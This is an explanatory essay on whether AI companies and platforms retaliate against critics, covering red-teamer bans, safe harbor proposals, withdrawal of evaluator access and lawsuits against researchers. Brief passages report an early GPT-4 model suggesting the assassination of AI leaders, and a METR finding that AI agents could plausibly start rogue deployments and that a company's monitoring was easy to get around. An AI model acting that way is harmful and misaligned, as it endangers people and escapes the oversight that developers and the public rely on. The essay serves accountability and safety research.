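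OpenAI's record is harder to judge because, as the campaign site No AI Lockout notes, the company publishes no table of bans and appeals comparable to Anthropic's. Anthropic's totals include bans for reasons ranging from repeated policy violations to opening accounts in unsupported countries, and do not show how many researchers it banned.

### What would show that a critic was singled out

Researchers who test models will trigger filters far more often than other users, so some will by chance lose their accounts soon after publishing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 researchers each publish one critical finding about a company in the same six months, and the company's filters ban 5 percent of them for their prompts alone. If those 50 bans are spread evenly over the 26 weeks, about two researchers will be banned in the week after they publish, even if nobody at the company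 has read their work. The number would probably be higher in practice, because people test hardest just before they publish.

The company's logs could show whether the ban was retaliation or coincidence, because they would record when the software first flagged the account and whether a person then intervened. If the flags had been accumulating for two months and an employee looked up the researcher by name an hour after the article appeared, the article almost certainly prompted the ban. If the company said it had merely noticed a serious violator, it would need to show that it also banned equally flagged users who had praised it.

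An outsider could in principle test for retaliation with an experiment. Two researchers would send identical test prompts from similar accounts, only one would publish criticism of the company, and both would wait to see whether they were suspended. One pair would prove little, but 50 pairs might reveal a pattern. However, the experiment would break Anthropic's policy, which forbids people to create several accounts to send similar inputs that violate it, so the company could ban every participant for a reason unrelated to the criticism.

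Privacy law gives researchers a slower way to learn why they were banned. The Debrief reported that Canadian law required Midjourney to give Boucher the data it held on him and its reason for the ban. A researcher with this data could compare its dates with the dates of publication. But a company can give its reason by naming the rule the researcher broke, without explaining why it enforced the rule when it did.

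### The safe harbor proposal

Shayne Longpre and 22 coauthors wrote the 2024 safe harbor paper to protect researchers without requiring them to prove any of this. Southen was a coauthor, so the paper's account of his bans is not independent confirmation. The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and said Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot assess the other cases.

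Longpre and colleagues compared the public policies of those four companies and of Google, Meta and Cohere. For each, they checked whether researchers could apply for access, whether the company offered any safe harbor, and whether it disclosed how it enforced its rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Even so, Midjourney repeatedly banned Southen without warning or justification.

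Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into someone else's account. They did not cover getting a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw the protection from researchers who had annoyed them.

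The paper also describes the experiences of its authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting, or chose milder problems than the ones they thought most important. The paper acknowledges that its sample was skewed because it left out everyone too worried to do the research at all. These experiences are fair evidence of a chilling effect among people who tested models, but they cannot show how large the effect was.

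One of the two parts of their proposal was a legal safe harbor. A company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for disclosing flaws, and would waive any terms that prohibited the work. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details private for 90 days, and respect other users' privacy. They could lose the protection if an investigation later found that they had broken these rules, but the company could not be the only judge of whether they had.

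Because a company that promises not to sue researchers could still suspend their accounts, "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also proposes a technical safe harbor. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any that it closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, which is the part of the proposal closest to a ban on retaliation.

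A company could identify researchers by letting universities and nonprofits approve them. Each institution would have its own credentials for the model and would be responsible for any misuse. This could fail if the company accepted only a few partners or left out its critics. A company that didn't want to give up control over approval could instead offer an appeals process with independent reviewers.

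In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, written for policymakers in June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre accused AI companies of "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who expose flaws. This is a little strong, because the companies' terms apply to everyone and some of them exist to stop real crimes. But a researcher deciding whether to publish may still feel threatened by a general rule, as OpenAI's departing staff did by a contract that everyone had to sign.

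### The copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for help. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally makes it illegal to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*, 2024).

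Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI systems to study bias, and share their methods and findings (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). In a letter supporting legal protection for such work, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies for security research, cited the safe harbor letter's many signatories as evidence of a likely chilling effect. NTIA (2024), the federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy, warned more generally that companies had misused access controls to resist research and censor criticism.

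The government refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, concluded that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms", not Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

The refusal was less of a defeat than it sounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the office also found that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201, so researchers had probably not needed the exemption for much of their work. Perlmutter was also right about where the difficulty lay, since even a complete exemption would have left Midjourney free to close Southen's account.

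### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI's widened safe harbor already covered research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs through which businesses pay outsiders to find security flaws, announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research that any business could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that adopters' promises include not taking legal action against researchers and supporting them if someone else does.

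The framework is voluntary and protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer service chatbot that runs on Claude. The bank can authorize an outsider to test the chatbot, but it cannot waive Anthropic's usage policy, which applies to people who use products built on Anthropic's models.

CyberScoop contrasted the framework with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic keep over their research programs. OpenAI selects members of its red teaming network from applicants and decides which of them to use. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who look for security flaws, but requires them to do no more than is needed to prove that a flaw exists and to notify the company before making it public. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

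| Source of protection | What it covers | What it leaves out or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safe harbor, as widened in 2024 | Security research, model vulnerability research and academic safety research | The exact scope, especially for researchers outside universities |
| Cohere's policy, as of 2024 | Some stress testing of its models | The exact scope |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy, as of January 2026 | Looking for and reporting security flaws | Going further than necessary, or publishing without notice |
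| HackerOne's framework, from January 2026 | Good-faith AI research on an adopter's systems | Companies that have not adopted it |

HackerOne's older *Safe Harbor* for security research also shows how much can depend on the words "good faith". It reasonably excludes research done for extortion, and it advises people to seek clarification before doing anything borderline. If the researcher and the company disagree afterward, they are supposed to consult common practice in security research. That is better than letting the company decide alone, but AI safety researchers have fewer settled practices to consult. For example, it is not obvious how many harmful answers someone needs to collect to show that a model gives them reliably.

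Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have adopted the 2024 proposal in full. Anthropic has instead created programs that relax its safeguards for approved users. In a September 2026 email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told the recipient that it would no longer block activities such as basic red teaming by default on the listed accounts. This gives a researcher something close to a technical safe harbor for cybersecurity work. But Anthropic chooses whom to admit, just as it chooses the outside evaluators with whom it negotiates deeper access.

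### Would a safe harbor shelter misuse?

The companies reply that a broad safe harbor would also protect people who want to cause harm. Criminals would claim to be doing research if that exempted them, and some dangerous users really are researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut off researchers who concealed their location and purpose while using Claude for possible bioweapons work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

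Longpre and colleagues answered that their safe harbor would protect only people who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. This condition works well for the legal half of the safe harbor, because a company can wait for the facts before deciding whether to sue, and someone who used a model to plan an attack would not be protected by calling it research.

Later review works less well for accounts, because a company may have only minutes to decide whether to stop a conversation. If the user is collecting instructions for a biological weapon, a fair review a month later is no use. The companies are right to want researchers in such fields to identify themselves first, and the proposal to have universities vouch for them rests on much the same reasoning.

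But most of the disputed research is not this dangerous. Southen's pictures of film characters could have led to a lawsuit against Midjourney, but not to anyone's death. The risk of misuse also does not explain why a company would keep a banned researcher's subscription fee or refuse to give a reason for the ban. The company could suspend a suspicious account immediately and still promise the researcher an independent review within a few days. It would have very little to lose from that review if its reasons were honest.

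## Withdrawing access to models

Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so an outside evaluator that loses access can't regain it by opening another account, as Reid Southen could after Midjourney closed his. The developer also doesn't need to cite a rule violation before withdrawing access, since it never owed the evaluator any.

No AI company appears to have openly cut off an established evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, for publishing criticism. This is more reassuring about METR than about other evaluators, because METR writes an unusual amount about its dealings with companies. Outsiders know much less about how companies treat government testers and small research groups. The closest known case involved one volunteer who had not published anything.

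### The tester OpenAI dropped in 2022

In August 2022, OpenAI gave Nathan Labenz, whose company was an early customer, a preview of the model it later released as GPT-4. He joined the red team, a group of about 30 people, and by his own account spent two months testing the model 80 hours a week without pay. Labenz wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the early version would help with almost anything. When he played an opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named some.

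Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the release but that the company was not close to having the model under control. OpenAI thanked him but would not discuss its safety plans. He then consulted friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to OpenAI's board. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. After a fellow red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, staff called Labenz to a video meeting. They said they had heard he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI" and removed him from the red team. They also told the director not to trust him, and the director stopped dealing with him.

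OpenAI's stated reason is plausible, because GPT-4 was secret and Labenz had discussed it with friends outside the company. OpenAI might have removed him even if he had praised the model to them. It had also already heard his criticism from him directly and had not removed him for it.

But a board member is an insider. If OpenAI's staff removed Labenz for complaining to the board, they retaliated. The director was entitled to know the secret, so telling the director to distrust Labenz didn't protect it, though it did protect the staff from awkward questions. Labenz is the only source for this, but he praises OpenAI warmly in the same essay, so he doesn't seem to have written it for revenge. There is about an even chance that the staff removed him because he complained to the board.

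OpenAI also closed early access to Sora, its video generator, after a protest in November 2024. About 300 artists had been testing the tool. Fortune (2024) reported that some of them put it online for anyone to use, along with an open letter accusing OpenAI of using them for publicity. In *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected that testers needed OpenAI's approval before they could share any output. Three hours after the leak, OpenAI temporarily shut out every artist in the program. This was probably not retaliation, because OpenAI would have had to stop the leak whatever the letter said. A better test of retaliation would be whether OpenAI later readmitted the protesters on the same terms as everyone else.

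### Cutting off competitors

AI companies are much more open about cutting off competitors. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude 3.x models that it had sold to Windsurf, a coding tool. News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be strange for Anthropic to supply a direct competitor, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

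Windsurf had been recommending Claude to its users, and it criticized Anthropic only after losing access. Anthropic restored access for paying users some weeks later, after OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf had fallen through. If Anthropic had been punishing Windsurf for criticism, it would hardly have restored access just after Windsurf criticized it.

On August 1, 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's reply that testing competitors' models is standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception is good evidence that Anthropic was acting as a competitor and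 not trying to avoid criticism, because safety evaluations were the work most likely to embarrass it.

A month later, Anthropic barred any company more than 50 percent owned by firms based in countries where it does not sell its models, such as China, from using them, wherever the company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites the risks that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they would copy Claude's abilities in order to compete with American developers. The rule applies equally to critics and admirers of Anthropic at these companies, though one could call it too broad.

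In January 2026, staff at xAI found that Claude no longer worked in Cursor, a coding tool. According to a memo from xAI cofounder Tony Wu, quoted by VentureBeat, Cursor said Anthropic was applying this policy to "all its major competitors". Competition is enough to explain the block, though Elon Musk's frequent criticism of other AI companies might lead an observer to suspect a grudge. OpenAI had already lost its access to Claude on similar grounds.

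OpenAI's decision about Cursor is harder to classify. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the tool and proposed November 12 as the final day. SpaceX by then owned xAI and Twitter. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that OpenAI could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Musk had also spent two years suing OpenAI and attacking it in public, and the bad feeling may well have influenced the decision. Still, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over mere reports that a competitor would buy it, so OpenAI would probably have dropped Cursor even if Musk had never criticized OpenAI.

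Governments can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models after the Trump administration, citing national security, told it to block foreigners from using them, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). Any foreign evaluator using those models lost access to them for reasons unrelated to anything they had written.

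### Facebook and New York University

Social media offers a clearer example of a company openly cutting off its critics. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, researchers at New York University, had thousands of volunteers install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook. The researchers used the data to show that Facebook was failing to label some political ads. Facebook (now Meta) told them to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021.

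Facebook said the extension collected people's data without their consent, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

When the researchers lost their accounts, they also lost access to Facebook's archive of political ads and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how posts spread. Facebook offered both to researchers, and removing access to them did not stop the extension from collecting data, so Facebook's privacy explanation does not account well for that part of the punishment. However, Facebook had objected to the extension for ten months and often acted against other people who copied data from its site. Even so, it was probably retaliating at least in part.

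The team's method may explain why the dispute became so public. Volunteers supplied the data, so Facebook could not end the project by not inviting the team. An AI company can end an evaluator's work on unreleased models that way, because the evaluator has to ask the company for access to each one.

### Excluding an evaluator quietly

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI could leave out any of these next time without formally withdrawing access. Without the chain of thought, METR could still report what the model did but would find it much harder to explain why.

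Quiet exclusion is difficult to detect because evaluators often get poor access anyway. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators frequently have limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes its security tests of AI models, which typically take about 48 to 72 hours. An evaluator who is given three days to test a model after publishing a critical report may therefore be getting the usual amount of time.

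| What the evaluator notices | Ordinary explanation | What would suggest retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not renew an agreement | It has changed its testing plans or run short of staff | It renews with evaluators who wrote kinder reports |
| An invitation arrives late | Other evaluators' tests take longer to run | The delays began after the critical report |
| Testing time is shorter | The company moved the release forward | Other evaluators kept their usual time for the same model |
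| Staff reply slowly | They are busy before a launch | They answer other evaluators promptly |

Most of the evidence in the last column requires evaluators to compare notes. Suppose that one evaluator publishes a harsh report and its testing time falls from 20 days to 6 for the next model, while an evaluator that published nothing harsh goes from 20 days to 8. Then 12 of the 14 days the first evaluator lost probably came from a tighter schedule rather than punishment, and the other two could easily be chance. (These figures are invented.) Evaluators could learn more by comparing several releases, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing the dates.

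A company that quietly stops inviting an evaluator also doesn't have to give a reason, so the evaluator, unlike Green in *McDonnell Douglas*, has no explanation to challenge.

Companies can weaken a model for certain users without telling them. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that in June 2026 Anthropic reversed a policy that "discreetly hamstrung" researchers who used its model Fable 5 to create competing models. The policy was about competition, but the same method would work against a critic. An evaluator who received a weakened model might simply report that the model was bad at the task.

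### What contracts allow

Some agreements let a company object to criticism before publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. The same condition applied when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, according to METR's account. OpenAI has an obvious reason to have lawyers check for trade secrets, but it is less clear why an independent evaluation needs approval from the communications team, whose usual job is to protect the company's reputation.

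There is no sign that OpenAI used this right to suppress METR's conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR publicly listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said the cuts had not affected the report's conclusions or tone. But a company that can block a report has less reason to withdraw access over it.

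METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which no company had a right to approve. METR wrote a separate private report for each company and let the company choose which of its private information could appear in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, OpenAI again had a right of approval, so the better terms evidently applied only to the one project.

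Paying customers can have more protection than evaluators. Cursor's contract entitled it to notice, and OpenAI gave it 76 days, which OpenAI described as the maximum under the contract. An evaluator whom a company invites separately for each model has no notice period. It can still test the model after release, as METR did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both as having no company involvement. Testing after release is too late to affect the decision to release, and the evaluator would not see the raw chain of thought of most American models.

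### What an absence of cases proves

Statistics can show how reassuring the lack of known withdrawals is. Suppose that evaluators with negotiated access have published 30 critical reports and that no company withdrew access after any of them. The number 30 is invented because nobody has made a reliable count. Suppose also, for now, that each report carried the same risk and that the outcomes were independent.

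If the chance of withdrawal after a report is *p*, the chance of seeing no withdrawals after 30 reports is (1 − *p*)^30. That chance is about 55 percent if *p* is 2 percent, and about 21 percent if *p* is 5 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.095, or about 10 percent. Dividing three by the number of reports gives a quick approximation of this bound.

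So a record of no cutoffs in 30 cases is compatible with companies cutting off almost one critic in ten. That figure is an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. But an evaluator that depends on access might reasonably hesitate to publish if it faced a 10 percent risk of losing it.

The calculation also assumes that every withdrawal would become public. Labenz waited about a year to tell his story, and others may never tell theirs. If only one withdrawal in four becomes known, the chance that a report leads to a known withdrawal is *p*/4. The data limit that figure to 9.5 percent, so *p* could be as high as 38 percent. If only one in ten becomes known, the bound rises to 95 percent, and an observer can learn almost nothing from the clean record.

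Real cases are not independent either. When a company decides to tolerate METR's criticism, the decision probably covers METR's next report as well. Suppose the 30 reports came from only six relationships between an evaluator and a company, and each company decided only once whether to tolerate criticism. The observer then has six pieces of evidence instead of 30, and the upper bound rises to 39 percent even if every withdrawal becomes public. If only one in four withdrawals becomes public, there is no useful upper bound.

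Evaluators also choose what to publish. If they hold back the reports most likely to anger a company, the 30 published reports provide little evidence of what would have happened had the others been published.

### Why open withdrawals are rare

One explanation is that companies tolerate criticism. The best evidence is METR's May 2026 report, which found that AI agents inside all four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). David Rein, a METR researcher whom Anthropic let work inside the company, found its monitoring systems trivially easy to get around (Wiblin, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026). OpenAI still gave METR extensive access to GPT-5.6 Sol weeks after the report, and METR was already planning a second round of tests. METR had also said publicly in April 2025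 that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, and OpenAI still let it evaluate GPT-5 that summer.

These findings were serious but fairly easy for a company to accept. Rein also found that the models were not yet capable enough to do much damage. All four companies had the problem, so none looked worse than its competitors.

Another explanation is that openly dropping a critic would do a company more harm than the criticism. Developers cite outside evaluations as a reason to trust them, and a public quarrel with METR would undermine that trust. Labenz's case fits this explanation well. He was unknown to most of the public and could not easily have complained without revealing that GPT-4 existed, so removing him did OpenAI very little harm at the time. But concern for reputation would only discourage open withdrawals, and a company could still reply slowly to a critic or invite someone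 else.

Evaluators may already be limiting what they say publicly. Labenz said he kept quiet, even after OpenAI removed him from the red team, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with the company. METR showed milder restraint in its May 2026 report, where it wrote that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies" on capabilities or safety. It may have had good scientific reasons, since the companies had shared different kinds of information. But companies would also mind a comparison most, because their customers and regulators could use it to choose between competitors.

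All three explanations are probably partly true. Tolerance is the most natural explanation for METR's continued access, though METR has not tested the companies' tolerance very hard. If METR named one of the four companies as clearly the least safe and that company kept sharing its models as fully as before, the case for tolerance would be much stronger. If the company kept working with METR but gave it only three days for testing and no access to the model's chain of thought, concern for reputation would look like the better explanation.

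## Lawsuits, complaints and political spending

Companies can also fight critics openly by suing them, reporting them to a regulator or paying for advertisements against them. An AI company can fairly argue that it has as much right as anyone to answer criticism, report lawbreaking and oppose laws it considers harmful.

A company's response to a critic looks more like retaliation the more it harms the critic without persuading anyone. A lawsuit can ruin a critic even if the judge finds it worthless, because the critic has to pay lawyers until the judge dismisses it. A rebuttal hurts the critic only if it persuades readers, who can also read the criticism. A strict definition of retaliation, covering any harmful act prompted by criticism, would include even a good rebuttal that embarrassed a professor.

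### How California's anti-SLAPP law works

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a lawsuit brought to burden or silence a speaker. The California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024) declares that there has been "a disturbing increase" in such suits and gives defendants a quick way to end them.

The defendant can file a special motion to strike within 60 days of receiving the complaint. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. This covers statements to legislators, regulators and courts, public statements on matters of public interest, and other conduct that furthers free speech, such as research for an article. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes the claim.

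A researcher who broke a contract to get data can still pass the first step, because the judge considers the breach only in the second step. A company can therefore still sue a critic who has defamed it or stolen from it.

The law also reduces what a weak lawsuit costs the critic. Discovery stops when the defendant files the motion, unless the judge allows some of it for good cause, and a plaintiff who loses normally pays the defendant's legal fees. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California*, a winning defendant who can show that the plaintiff sued to harass or silence them can then sue for damages in a "SLAPPback". Defendants who file frivolous motions have to pay the plaintiff's fees.

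The motion works only against a legal claim, so it could not have helped the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. It also doesn't apply to claims under federal law, and its protection has become less certain in federal courts. Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* explains that, after the Ninth Circuit's unanimous 2025 decision in *Gopher Media v. Melone*, defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can no longer appeal immediately, so they may have to pay for the rest of the case first. Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court's January 2026 decision in *Berk v. Choy*, a Delaware medical malpractice case, raises questions about how federal courts should apply California's law, because it strengthened the principle that state laws must give way to federal rules of procedure.

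### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X, the social media company formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in federal court in July 2023, nine months after Elon Musk bought the platform. X was not an AI developer at the time, so the lawsuit is better evidence of how Musk treats critics than of how AI developers treat them. X joined Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2025, and xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

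The center is a nonprofit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation. In February 2023, it estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. X alleged that at least eight advertisers paused their spending after seeing the center's publications, and that the company lost at least tens of millions of dollars.

X sued over how the center had collected data. The center had used automated software to copy posts, a practice called scraping. X also alleged that the center had used a login borrowed from the European Climate Foundation to search X's data on Brandwatch, a social media analysis service. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to allege that the center's statements were false.

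In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer rejected all four claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, striking the three state claims under the anti-SLAPP law and dismissing the federal claim under the ordinary rules.

| Claim | What X alleged | Why Breyer rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The center scraped posts, which X's terms of service forbade | The lost revenue came from the center's speech, and nobody could have foreseen X's other costs when the center accepted the terms in 2019 |
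| Violation of the federal computer hacking law | The center used Brandwatch without permission | X alleged no technological harm, such as corrupted files |
| Interference with a contract, and inducing its breach (two claims) | The center made Brandwatch break its promise to X to keep the data secure | Any security failure came before the center's access, and X was again seeking damages for the effects of speech |

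X argued that it would have had the same claims if the center had taken the data but not published its February 2023 report. But its lawyers conceded at the hearing that X had not alleged any damages it would have suffered if the center had scraped the posts and thrown them away. This concession is about X's losses rather than its motive, and Breyer accepted that X might conceivably have wanted to sue a scraper who published nothing. But a company that mainly cared about data security would be expected to describe some harm to its data.

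Breyer said the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He added that X might also have wanted to discourage other critics, and that the damages it demanded were presumably enough to "torpedo the operations of a small nonprofit". He refused to let X revise its contract claim, partly because he suspected X wanted to make the center spend more time and money defending itself.

He inferred this from the complaint and the arguments, without seeing X's internal messages. But X filled many paragraphs of its own complaint with objections to the center's reports, which a claim about scraping did not need. The lawsuit was probably retaliation, even if X was also annoyed about the scraping.

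X also sued the center's unnamed "supporters and funders", noting that a US senator had called the center a "foreign dark money group". Breyer found these allegations too vague. OpenAI later suspected that its own critics had hidden backers. It subpoenaed the critics to find out but did not sue them.

In a footnote, Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been canceled, stalled or redirected. More than half of those interviewed feared that X would sue them over their findings or data. The survey doesn't show how many studies stopped because of that fear, and Reuters, which reported the survey, also blamed X's restructuring for curtailing research. But the survey is decent evidence of a chilling effect well beyond the one group X had sued.

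X appealed, arguing that its claims are about "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data" and that the center gathered the data for activism rather than news reporting, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The center replied that the complaint was really about its critical reports, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. EFF, a digital rights group, agrees with the center.

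At a hearing around the end of September 2026, one appeals judge questioned the contract damages in X's case and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if X wins, Breyer could still be right about its motive, since a company can bring a valid claim in order to punish someone.

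### X and Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a liberal watchdog, reported in 2023 that major companies' ads were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued the group in Texas that November, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

This time, in its suit against Media Matters, X attacked the reporting directly. In August 2024, a federal judge who owned shares in Tesla, another of Musk's companies, let the case go ahead (Hetzner, 2024, *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media*). A year later he refused for the second time to move the case to California, even though an appeals court had overturned his first refusal (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). In April 2026, the court ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its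 employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters won an order blocking those suits, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in December 2025 because the group had waited too long to request it. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight.

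Where a lawsuit is filed evidently matters a great deal. The center could use California's anti-SLAPP law against most of X's claims, and it got the case dismissed in eight months. Media Matters was sued in a state where the federal appeals court does not let defendants use the state's anti-SLAPP law, and it was still handing over documents after almost two and a half years. A company that can choose where to sue may therefore be able to influence how much a critic has to spend.

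It is harder to say whether the Media Matters suits are retaliation. Anyone who sues over a false story sues because of what it says, so suing over Media Matters' reporting is not by itself proof of retaliation. If X sincerely believes that Media Matters misled readers, it is entitled to ask a court for damages. Musk's threat and the suits in three countries suggest that he also wanted the litigation itself to harm Media Matters. The Texas judge's decision to let the case proceed supports X's position only modestly, because judges at that stage normally assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

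### Have AI developers sued their critics?

No AI developer appears to have sued a researcher, journalist or nonprofit over criticism in 2025 or 2026, or to have publicly threatened to sue one. This is more reassuring than the lack of known cases in which a company withdrew an evaluator's access, because lawsuits are normally public and a nonprofit that needs help with its legal bills has good reason to publicize one. Threatening letters are easier to miss, because recipients who give in may never mention them.

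Suing a critic would also be risky for an AI company. In California it might have to pay the critic's lawyers. If the case went ahead, the critic could use discovery to demand evidence about whether the criticism was true. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggested that X had avoided a defamation claim for this reason. An AI company that sued someone for calling its safety testing inadequate might have to hand over the test results.

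### OpenAI's complaint about a nonprofit

In 2025, OpenAI reported the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), which summarizes a Politico report, describes a complaint accusing the coalition of breaking lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, alleged "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and asked the commission to investigate immediately. The coalition had supported a bill that could have hindered OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI had already tried to subpoena the coalition about its funding. Neither OpenAI nor the commission appears to have announced the outcome.

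OpenAI would probably not have reported a group that supported its restructuring, even if that group had broken the same rules. But people seldom report their allies, and OpenAI's critics had also asked officials to act against the company.

The complaint suited OpenAI's stated concern better than its subpoenas did. If the coalition had concealed who was paying for its lobbying, the commission was the right body to tell, and an official would decide what the coalition had to disclose. A complaint also costs the target little if the regulator rejects it promptly, although a long investigation could cost as much as a lawsuit.

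The main question is whether OpenAI had good reason to believe the accusation. The public evidence of a link to Musk was poor, but the coalition could have broken lobbying rules without his help. Unless OpenAI knew that its allegations were baseless, the complaint was ordinary opposition to a political adversary. If the coalition had sued over it, OpenAI could itself have tried to use the anti-SLAPP law, which protects statements to official bodies.

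### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, helped write the RAISE Act, which imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. When he ran for Congress in 2026, a super PAC called Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the super PAC's funders. Leading the Future favors lighter regulation of AI and had raised more than $100 million by the primary, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

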